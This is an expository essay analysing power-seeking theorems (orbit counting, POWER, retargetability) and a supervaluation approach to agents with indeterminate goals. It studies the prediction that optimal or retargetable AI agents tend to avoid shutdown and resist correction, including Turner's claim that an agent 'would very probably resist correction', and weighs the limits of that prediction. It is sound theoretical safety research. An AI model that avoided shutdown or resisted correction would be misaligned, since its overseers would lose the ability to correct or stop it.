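# Power-seeking theorems when a prediction must hold under every admissible reward function

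## Indeterminate goals and predictions that hold under all of them

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate, or instrumental, goal as a means. The usual examples of instrumental goals are survival, resources and open options. Because each of these adds to what an agent can bring about, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often group them as power. Researchers formalise the idea in power-seeking theorems. They define a class of environments, consider the goals an agent might have there, and prove how widely those goals favour the more powerful option.

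An agent may have no single definite goal, although discussion of these theorems usually assumes that it has one, whether or not an observer knows what it is. An instruction such as "keep the garden tidy" fits several rankings of the same outcomes, and perhaps nothing about the agent or its history makes one of those rankings its real goal. A strict policy for predicting such an agent is to accept a prediction only when it is true under every acceptable way of making the goal precise. Logicians call this kind of reasoning supervaluation, and they developed it to handle names that refer to nothing and vague words.

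### From useful to pursued

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and circumstances. He concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". For example, an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay doesn't value its own existence, but it will count more grains if it still exists next year. Even the goal of making 32 paperclips can lead to unlimited acquisition if acquiring and using resources has no downside for the agent, because it can always use more of them to recheck that it has made 32.

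Bostrom wanted a way to predict agents whose final goals are almost entirely unknown. An observer would have better evidence if the designers succeeded in building in a particular goal, or if the agent inherited its motives from a human template. Bostrom claims that one can expect a superintelligent agent to pursue the convergent values, but not foresee the particular actions it will take.

Bostrom's sentence relies heavily on the word "implying", and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits it there into two claims. Goal Realization says that some things would help an agent achieve its goal, for many goals. Goal Pursuit says that many agents would probably go after those things. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter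 too. Knowing that money is useful therefore does little to predict what a person with several goals will do to get it.

I think the gap is narrower than the bank example suggests in one respect.

The example takes one goal at a time. If an agent's "goal" instead means everything it cares about, weighed together, then fairness is already part of the goal, and robbing the bank is not the best option. The theorems use "goal" in this all-inclusive sense. Whether an agent pursues power that would be useful to it therefore depends on whether the powerful option is best overall and whether the agent reliably does what is best by its own goal.

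The phrase "a wide range of final goals" could mean many, most or nearly all goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes it to mean that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue the instrumental goal in question.

### States, actions and rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Such a process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions, together with a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state. A policy assigns an action to every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, standing for how much the agent values being there. Finally there is a discount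 rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total from any state.

A cleaning robot at its charger can switch off permanently or roll into the hall. From the hall, it can go to the kitchen or the study, where it then stays forever. The reward function assigns 1 to the kitchen, 0.95 to being off, and 0 to everything else. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, switching off is worth 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8.55. Going to the kitchen is worth 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, because the robot gets there one step later, so the optimal policy is to switch off. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 94.05 and 98.01, so the optimal policy is to go to the kitchen. The optimal policy can therefore depend on the discount factor even when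 the environment and reward function are fixed.

Tarsney uses a different setting, the decision tree. The agent moves along branches, some of which depend on its choices and some on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. There are no rewards along the way and no discounting. An indeterminate goal is easier to understand in this simpler setting.

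### When no fact selects one utility function

An agent's goal is indeterminate when there is no fact about which goal it has, not merely when an observer doesn't know the goal.

Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals with a probability distribution over utility functions that has no bias between outcomes and rules out no function in advance. "Probably the agent wants power" then expresses a degree of belief about which function is the agent's own. If the agent's goals are indeterminate, so that none of the functions is its own, it is unclear what the probability would refer to. An unweighted set of utility functions is a more natural way to represent such goals.

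Economists already use such sets for people whose preferences are incomplete. Textbook decision theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, an agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that this is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. It gives the example of a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. For this consumer, gaining one of each is an improvement, but trading two oranges for four apples is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as making no trade.

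Two utility functions are enough to reproduce this pattern. Let one count an apple as 3 and an orange as 1, and let the other reverse the weights. One more of each fruit scores 4 on both. Four apples for two oranges scores 12 − 2 = 10 on the first and 4 − 6 = −2 on the second, so the functions disagree about the trade, and the consumer has no preference about it. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, state the general rule for a set U of utility functions:

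x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The utility function is called determinate when the set U has just one member. A larger set may reflect real incompleteness in the agent's preferences, or only that a planner has not identified them. The formula is the same in both cases, so the interpretation has to be added separately.

The rule also leaves some choices unpredicted, because an option can be at least as good as its rival under every function but strictly better under only some. Under the others the two tie, and the agent could choose either. Predicting the choice outright therefore requires one option to be strictly better under every function. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies the preferences for which there is a well-behaved set of functions that avoids this problem, because every function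 in the set preserves strict preferences as well as indifferences.

One can also start from a preference relation and call every utility function that respects it admissible, as *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) does. With finitely many alternatives, the preferences shared by all those functions are exactly the original ones. So if only some of an agent's preferences are settled, those determine which functions are admissible. If the agent has only a vague instruction, it is less clear which functions to admit.

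### Supertruth

The logical work begins with *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (van Fraassen, 1966). Pegasus does not exist, so "Pegasus has a white hind leg" seems to be neither true nor false. Van Fraassen considers every way of assigning such a sentence a truth value and keeps whatever is the same under all of them. Some assignments make this sentence true and others make it false, so it still has no truth value. "Pegasus has a white hind leg or does not" is true under every assignment, so a supervaluation counts it as true.

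Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, applies the method to vague language. An admissible precisification gives a vague word a sharp boundary without changing the clear cases. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, give the example of "old", which one may sharpen to 60 and over or to 65 and over, but not to 10 and over. Jim, who is 64, is old on the first sharpening but not on the second, so "Jim is old" is neither true nor false. For Fine, a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. Such a sentence is usually called supertrue. A sentence is superfalse if it is false on every one, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Fine sees this as a refusal to be pedantic, because a vague sentence can still be true as long as its truth does not depend on which precise meaning the speaker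 settles on.

Precisifications also have to respect the connections between words. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is indeterminate, and so is "the blob is red". But any sharpening that moves the blob out of red moves it into pink, so "it is pink or red" is supertrue and "it is pink and red" is superfalse. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, and they are the main argument for the method. Giving borderline sentences a third truth value, "indefinite", cannot reproduce them, because "pink or pink" and "pink or red" both join two indefinite sentences, yet only the second is true.

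This goes a little further than the economists' rule. Piggins and Salles explain that when two options are unranked, an incomplete ordering makes "x is better than y" false. Supervaluation makes it neither true nor false. The difference matters to a forecaster, who can deny a false statement but can neither assert nor deny an indeterminate one.

To apply this to an agent, we work out what it would do if it chose optimally under each of its admissible goals, then check whether the prediction holds in every case. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* uses a closely related procedure, with sets of probability functions in place of utility functions. In that paper, an act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under all the functions, and its permissibility is indeterminate if it is permissible under only some of them.

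### Keeping the garden tidy

Suppose someone tells an agent to keep the garden tidy, and it has time for one job this afternoon. It can mow the lawn, rake the leaves or leave the garden alone. Under one admissible utility function, u₁, tidiness mostly means neat grass. Under another, u₂, it mostly means nothing lying about, and a third, u₃, gives weight to both.

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
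| Lawn mown, leaves still lying | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Leaves raked, grass still long | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Garden left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent mows if its goal is u₁ or u₃ and rakes if its goal is u₂, which gives these results:

| Prediction | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It mows | true | false | true | indeterminate |
| It rakes | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| It mows or rakes | true | true | true | supertrue |
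| It mows and rakes | false | false | false | superfalse |
| It leaves the garden alone | false | false | false | superfalse |

The prediction "it mows or rakes" holds under every admissible reward function, although neither "it mows" nor "it rakes" does. This prediction is useful to anyone who wants to know whether the garden will get some attention. The agent will still end up doing one particular job. Calling "it mows" indeterminate means that the agent's goal does not determine which job it does, even if it chooses optimally. Some quirk of the agent's construction may determine this instead.

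The prediction fails even though two of the three functions favour mowing, because it must hold under all three. Adding up the values for each action is not a sound alternative, because the totals depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Mowing currently beats raking by 2.0 to 1.9. Doubling every number under u₂ would not change any choice made by an agent with that goal, but it would change the totals to 2.3 for mowing and 2.9 for raking. Such rescaling does not affect whether a prediction holds under every function.

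Which predictions are supertrue depends on the available options and on which reward functions are admissible. If the rake is broken, the choice is between mowing and doing nothing, all three functions rank mowing higher, and "it mows" becomes supertrue. But suppose someone thinks a garden is tidiest when nobody interferes with it, and proposes a fourth function that ranks leaving it alone highest. If that function is admissible, "it mows or rakes" changes from supertrue to indeterminate, however many other functions favour doing some work. Fine officially treats admissibility as a primitive notion, which means the theory does not define it.

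The apples and oranges example shows the same pattern, but here it causes a problem. Lederman considers a coin toss that decides whether the consumer trades two oranges for four apples or two apples for four oranges. Under either of the two utility functions above, one result scores 10 and the other −2, so the toss has an expected utility of 4 and is better than not trading. Yet the consumer prefers neither result to not trading. Lederman finds it hard to accept that the toss is better, since the consumer will end up with only one of the results, and develops a theory that avoids this conclusion by giving up the standard independence axiom. Supervaluation makes the case look less odd. "One of the two results is better than not trading" is supertrue because it holds under each function, even though it is indeterminate which result is better. Whether this justifies taking the bet is a further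 question, and anyone who predicts choices under risk from a set of utility functions assumes an answer to it.

Here "admissible" applies only to goals, and an admissible goal is one acceptable way of making the agent's indeterminate goal precise. Decision theorists also use the word for acts, usually meaning an act that no other available act dominates. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, for instance, compare several concepts of admissibility for acts when preferences are only partial.

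People worry that the agent will seek power, which is more consequential than mowing. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. But mowing was also optimal under most of the admissible reward functions, and "it mows" was still indeterminate because it did not hold under all of them. The theorem therefore does not by itself show that "the agent will seek power" holds under every admissible reward function.

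## What the orbit-counting theorems prove

A reward function that gives 1 to being off and 0 to every other state makes shutdown optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore could not prove that every optimal policy avoids shutdown, and tried to prove that optimal policies avoid it for most reward functions. But there are infinitely many reward functions, and it isn't obvious how to count them. They start from a single reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count within that list. The list is called the function's orbit, and it is always finite.

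### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment of eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is a terminal state, so the agent can never leave it. Left and right can be pictured as rooms, each with an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner. From either entrance, the agent can move to either corner of that room. In the right room, it can then stay in either corner or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower corner, but from the upper corner it must move to the lower one. Once the agent leaves the start state, it can't return.

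Going right therefore offers everything that going left does, plus the chance to remain in an upper corner. To make this precise, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the states it leads to. The visit distribution of a policy π from a state s is

f(γ) = e(s₀) + γ E[e(s₁)] + γ² E[e(s₂)] + …

where s₀ = s, the later states are those the agent passes through under π, and e(x) is a list with a 1 in the entry for state x and 0 in all the others. Each entry of f is a discounted count of the agent's visits to one state. If the agent goes right and settles in the upper corner, the entry for the start is 1, the entry for the right entrance is γ, and the entry for the corner is γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ). The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so all a policy can do is distribute a fixed quantity of visits among the states.

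To get the value of a policy, multiply each entry by the reward for that state and add up the results. The best value available from s is then

V*(s, γ) = max f(γ) · r, taken over all f in F(s),

where r is the list of rewards and F(s) is the set of all visit distributions the agent can produce from s. F(s) is the agent's option set. It depends only on the environment, and the reward function only determines which member is best. This separation is what makes the theorems possible, because one can compare option sets without knowing the goal.

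Some options make no difference, such as moving back and forth between the corners of the right room, which earns a weighted average of their rewards and so is never better than staying in the better corner. Turner and colleagues write F_nd(s) for the options that are uniquely best under at least one reward function and discount rate, and they often need to look only at these. Moving back and forth in the left room belongs to this set because it is the only way to keep collecting the upper corner's reward.

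### Optimality probability and POWER

Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action a in state s is

P_D(s, a, γ) = the probability that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes a in s.

If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal. The distribution D can put all its weight on one reward function, and then each action's optimality probability is 0 or 1. If that function rewards only the left entrance, going left has probability 1 and going right has probability 0. The reverse holds if it rewards only the right entrance. Optimality probability therefore depends heavily on D.

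The definition of power starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure this ability by the average of V* over the reward functions in D, with two adjustments:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total, which would otherwise tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards, under the best policy for each reward function. An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high.

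Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The average of one such number is 1/2, and the average of the larger of two is 2/3. Let u be the reward in a room's upper corner and l the reward in its lower corner.

| Agent's position | Best weighted average of later rewards | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | the reward for shutdown | 1/2 |
| Left room, lower corner | (max(l, u) + γl)/(1 + γ) | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
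| Right room, lower corner | max(l, u) | 2/3 |

In the left room, an agent that stays in the lower corner gets l at every step. An agent that alternates gets u, l, u, l and so on, which has a weighted average of (u + γl)/(1 + γ). Since l equals (l + γl)/(1 + γ), the two plans differ only in whether the first term of the numerator is u or l, and the agent picks the larger. With γ = 0.9, POWER in the left room is about 0.59, between the values for shutdown and the right room.

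This ranking also depends on D. If D puts all its weight on the function that rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER possible. So Turner and colleagues need a sense of "most" that covers comparisons of both POWER and optimal actions.

### Swapping the rooms

Let φ swap the entrance, upper corner and lower corner of the left room with the matching places in the right room, leaving the start and shutdown fixed. Applying φ to any option in the left room gives an option that the agent has in the right room. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the option set for going right contains a copy of the option set for going left.

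Now take any reward function R under which going left is strictly better than going right. Let φR be the same function with the rewards of the two rooms exchanged. Then

value of right under φR ≥ value of left under R > value of right under R ≥ value of left under φR.

The first inequality holds because φR puts the left room's rewards in the right room, where the agent can do everything it could do on the left. The middle inequality is the assumption about R. The last inequality holds because φR puts the right room's rewards in the left room, where the agent can do no more than it could on the right. So going right is strictly better than going left under φR.

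The swap turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right. It never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many functions in the orbit favour right as favour left. The argument still holds when shutdown is an option, because the swap leaves shutdown's value unchanged. If left is the best of all three options under R, right is the best of all three under φR. The proof requires that applying the swap twice undoes it. Otherwise φ could carry the left room's options into the right room without carrying the right room's rewards back to the left, and the last inequality could fail.

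The argument doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the reward is 1 in the lower right and upper left corners, and 0 everywhere else. Going right is better, because on the left the agent can collect the reward only every other step. After the swap, the rewards are in the upper right and lower left corners. The agent can stay in either corner, so left and right tie, and no function that favours left offsets the original function.

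### The exact meaning of "most"

For a comparison between two actions, the majority claim in Turner and colleagues is as follows:

*For every reward function R, the number of functions in R's orbit under which a is optimal and a′ is not is at least as large as the number under which a′ is optimal and a is not.*

For every reward function, at least half of the untied members of its orbit favour option a, whenever any are untied. Turner and colleagues state the definition more generally, for distributions over reward functions. They permute a distribution by permuting the rewards of every function in it, then count the permuted distributions under which some quantity, such as POWER or optimality probability, is higher for one option than for the other. A single reward function is the special case of a distribution that puts all its probability on that function.

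The two-room environment is small enough to count by hand. Set γ = 0.9 and compare going right with going left:

| Rewards to assign | Orbit size | Favour right | Favour left | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one 1 and seven 0s | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| two 1s and six 0s | 28 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The ties include every function under which shutdown beats both rooms, because then neither left nor right is optimal. The orbit of eight satisfies the majority claim even though its untied members split evenly. A function that gives all states the same reward is alone in its orbit, and all options tie under it, yet that orbit also satisfies the claim, so the claim is weaker than the word "most" suggests.

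For this reason, Turner and colleagues usually add a second statement about when the reverse claim fails. The right room has an option that the left room can't match, staying in the upper corner, and this option is uniquely best under some reward functions. Going left therefore cannot have the same kind of majority, and in at least one orbit going right has strictly more support. This happens in the orbit of 28, although eight of its members still favour going left.

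The order of the quantifiers also limits what one can infer about a particular function R. In every orbit, at least as many functions favour going right as favour the alternative, but R may be in the minority of its orbit. The claim doesn't need a probability distribution over goals, which helps when an agent's goal is indeterminate. It doesn't settle whether every permuted function is an acceptable reading of that goal.

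If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states doesn't change the joint distribution, so the orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for it. The ordering in the POWER table is an example.

### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 shows that if F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has an option in F_nd(s) outside that copy, the reverse claim fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that has shut down can only remain shut down. An agent in either lower corner has a copy of that option, because it can stay there, and it also has at least one other option. So shutdown has less POWER than either corner for most distributions. The proposition does not establish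 whether an optimal agent would choose the state with more POWER.

Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Suppose that the options available after taking a in state s contain a copy of the options available after taking a′. Two conclusions follow, each with its own extra condition:

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′, for most distributions with bounded rewards.
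- If the agent can get from s to the places that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is optimal at least as often as a′, for most distributions.

Both conclusions again hold at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. The reverse claims fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if the action a offers an additional option that is uniquely best for some reward function. Going left and going right satisfy all these conditions.

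In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gives an everyday example. Before going shopping, you can call a friend and either ask for a lift or say that you hate them. Anything you could do after the insult, such as going to the shop by yourself, you could also do after asking for a lift, and asking keeps open the additional option of getting the lift.

It is less clear how much Proposition 6.9 implies about shutdown. In the two-room environment, the agent can shut down in one step but needs two to reach a corner where it can stay. The visit distribution for shutting down has γ/(1 − γ) in a single entry. Every visit distribution for going right has γ in the entry for the entrance, so no relabelling of states can turn one into the other. The proposition therefore does not apply to the choice between shutting down and going right. It does not apply to the cleaning robot's choice either, because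 reaching the kitchen takes one step longer than switching off.

The proposition would apply if the agent could step directly from the start into a place where it can remain. But a small difference in timing can break the match, and Turner calls the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" on AXRP.

### Shutdown when only the long run matters

The timing problem disappears if the agent cares only about its average reward per step over an infinite future. What it earns on the way to its destination then makes no difference. Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run:

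d = the limit of (1 − γ) f(γ) as γ approaches 1.

If the agent goes right and settles in the upper corner, d has a 1 for that corner and 0 for everything else, including the entrance. If it shuts down, d has a 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else. Swapping the corner and shutdown states turns each distribution into the other.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, or long-run outcomes, reachable from s: D₁ and D₂. Suppose that D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and that the states appearing in either set appear in no outcome outside the two sets that could be uniquely best. Then for most distributions over reward functions, D₁ is at least as likely as D₂ to contain an optimal outcome. If D₁ also has an outcome outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the same claim with D₁ and D₂ swapped is false. Proposition 6.12 is the matching result for POWER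 at γ = 1. If the long-run outcomes reachable from one state contain a copy of those reachable from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions.

Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown. Suppose there are at least two states in which the agent can end up permanently, and let x be any one of them. Then for most distributions, ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often as ending up in x. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim fails. The corollary needs much less symmetry than Proposition 6.9. In its proof, D₂ contains only x, D₁ contains every other long-run outcome, and it is enough to swap x with one other permanent state.

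By itself, the corollary implies only that optimal agents tend not to stay in x. They may still pass through it. But if x is a terminal state, such as shutdown, an agent that enters it can't leave, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must avoid x altogether.

In the cleaning robot example, there are twenty ways to assign the five rewards (1, 0.95 and three 0s) to the five states. If only the long-run average matters, the robot should switch off in the six cases where being off has a higher reward than both the kitchen and the study. In twelve cases it should leave and settle in a room. In the other two, the charger and the hall have the only positive rewards, so all three destinations tie at zero.

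Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but ignore its score, and consider a position where a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left. Death leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes reachable. So most reward functions favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with playing well.

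The paper's example assumes that the final screen shows the board as it was when the player died, so different games end in different states. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended in the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that agents maximizing average reward would then not necessarily tend to prefer survival. Filan thought this made such agents a poor model of how smart agents would behave, and Turner agreed. I think the more general lesson is that the corollary is about the number of distinct destinations, which depends partly on which differences the modeller chooses to include in the description of a state.

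In the same interview, Turner described a more extreme case, in which a utility function can assign any value to any complete history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, just as many of these utility functions favour one action as favour another. The tendency to avoid shutdown appears when rewards depend on states that many histories share.

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward, which gives no weight to rewards received before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. Its extension to very patient agents that discount future reward is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. However, they leave it to future work to connect optimality under average reward with optimality at γ close to 1.

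### How far the count reaches

The rankings hold only for pairs. Proposition 6.6 implies that shutdown has less POWER than the left room for most distributions, and that the left room has less than the right room for most distributions. As Turner and colleagues point out, these need not be the same distributions. If each comparison held for 60% of an orbit, both might hold together for only 20%. So the results don't imply that the complete order holds for most distributions.

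An action that leads to less POWER can also be more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, under uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER depends on the mean of the best attainable value, which large gains under a few reward functions can raise, whereas optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal, however small the margin. Turner and colleagues compare optimality probability to a median.

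On AXRP, Turner illustrates the difference with a teleporter that can take you anywhere on Earth except one spot. Upgrading it to reach that spot too would take a step and give you more power, but for most destinations the upgrade would be a waste of time. "Optimal policies tend to seek power" is therefore a claim about particular environments that does not follow from the definition of POWER.

The theorems assume a finite, fully observable environment and describe only optimal policies. They also rely on exact copies of option sets, which are hard to find when the environment has irregular randomness. Turner suspects that changing a transition probability by 0.0001 would not destroy the power-seeking tendency, but the paper has no theorem for approximate copies.

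The assumption of optimality also affects the definition of POWER. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can buy a ticket counts as having the power to win. Turner and colleagues propose a variant that uses the policies the agent would actually find, but their main results don't use it. They also have no theorem about when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

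The assumption that matters most for prediction is that every member of an orbit counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. AI designers, after all, try to write good reward functions. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a member that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may well be right, but this is a claim about designers and their methods, and permuting reward functions can't establish it.

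Turner draws a bolder conclusion in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes these theorems and later ones with larger majorities. Turner argues that, since most goals conflict with ours, the theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction". The step from "most" to "very probably" assumes that the process that gives an agent its goal resembles a fair draw from an orbit, or at least does not strongly favour the minority. Turner is more cautious on AXRP, saying that the 2021 paper alone shouldn't significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk.

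## Retargetability and the size of the majority

Trained agents rarely choose optimally, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a majority claim without assuming optimality. It assumes instead that the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that rearranging the input that sets the agent's goal can change the agent's choice. Thorstad points out that most later power-seeking theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues. The 2022 theorem keeps the orbits and the swap argument, and adds a minimum size for the majority.

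### Pac-Man with three endings

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways. Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. A utility function assigns the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order, so its orbit has six members. The table shows what four kinds of agent do under each of the six utility functions.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer picks | Minimizer picks | Boltzmann agent survives with probability | Satisficer survives with probability |
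|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | death | apple | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | death | cherry | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | apple | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | apple | cherry | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | death | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | death | over 0.999 | 1 |

A maximizer dies under two of the six functions, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), where the entries are the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple. In the first, exchanging the utilities of death and the cherry gives (5, 10, 0), and exchanging those of death and the apple gives (0, 5, 10). The same exchanges turn the second into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). Pac-Man survives under all four results. Each function that favours death therefore leads to two that favour survival, with no overlap, so four of the six functions favour survival.

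The other agents don't maximize anything, but the pattern is similar. A minimizer picks the worst ending and survives under four of the six functions. A Boltzmann agent picks each ending with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the ending's utility and a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. With T = 1, survival is more likely than death under four functions. The satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3, which makes survival more likely under two functions and equally likely under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli describe survival as strictly more likely than death in two thirds of the cases for all four agents, but their own figures for the satisficer show these ties.

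### From one permutation to n

Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) and B the larger one (the cherry and the apple). Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be a utility function, a reward function or any other input that permutations can rearrange. A parameter θ is dissenting if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ).

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ that reverses the inequality for every dissenting parameter:

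p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

This is enough for the ordinary majority claim, by the same argument as for the two rooms. To get a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli define n-fold retargetability. For each orbit, there must be n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ with these properties:

- Applying any of them to a dissenting parameter gives a parameter that makes B more likely than A.
- The new parameter still belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
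- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different dissenting ones.

Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit,

number of parameters favouring B ≥ n × number of parameters favouring A.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose an orbit contains m dissenting parameters. Applying φ₁ to them gives m parameters in the same orbit that favour B. These are distinct because a permutation can be undone, so it can't map two parameters to the same one. Applying φ₂ gives another m, and so on up to φₙ. These groups don't overlap, because different permutations never produce the same parameter. The orbit therefore contains at least n × m parameters that favour B.

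Among the parameters in an orbit that aren't tied, at most m/(m + nm) = 1/(n + 1) make A more likely than B. Counting ties, B is at least as likely as A under at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in every orbit. For the maximizer playing Pac-Man, n is 2, so the guaranteed share is two thirds.

This proof needs the ban on overlaps. Turner and Tadepalli show why with a procedure that assigns utilities 1, 2 and 3 to the endings and favours death under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival under the other three arrangements. Exchanging death with either the cherry or the apple always reverses the choice. But both exchanges turn the three functions that favour death into the same three that favour survival, so the split is three to three even though two permutations reverse the choice.

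A more general result makes it unnecessary to check these conditions separately for each procedure. It applies to every agent whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A. Each copy must come from a swap of outcomes that carries A into part of B while leaving the other copies and the full set of options unchanged. The result covers the four agents in the table, an agent that samples a few options at random and takes the best, and one that picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options.

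Having more options isn't enough without the copies. Suppose that Pac-Man, if he survives, can't choose a fruit outright but must choose between a gamble with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and one with those odds reversed. There are still two ways to survive and one way to die, but no relabelling of outcomes turns certain death into a gamble. The utilities 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the cherry, the apple and death in six ways. A maximizer dies in the two cases where death is worth 10. It also dies in the two where death is worth 9, because the better gamble is then worth only 7. Death is therefore optimal for four of the six utility functions.

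### Two rooms and Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli return to the two-room environment and again assume that only the long-run average reward matters. The agent can stay permanently in four places: shutdown, the lower left corner and either corner on the right. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the other three gives n = 3. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, whereas the 2021 theorem guaranteed only half.

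The guarantee includes cases where avoiding shutdown only ties for optimal. The reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other seven has an orbit of eight functions. Avoiding shutdown is strictly optimal under four of them, and shutting down is strictly optimal under one. The other three reward a state that the agent can't return to, so under those every destination ties at zero. Counting these ties, avoiding shutdown is optimal under seven of the eight.

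Turner and Tadepalli suggest, without calculating the figure, that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal in the full game of Pac-Man.

Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure across many rooms. Consider an agent that plays for 1,000 steps and cares only about what is then on the screen. Some of the reachable screens can appear only if the player has left the first room. Call these "leave" screens and the rest "stay" screens. If the agent maximizes the reward assigned to the final screen, the theorem applies with

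n = (number of "leave" screens) / (number of "stay" screens), rounded down.

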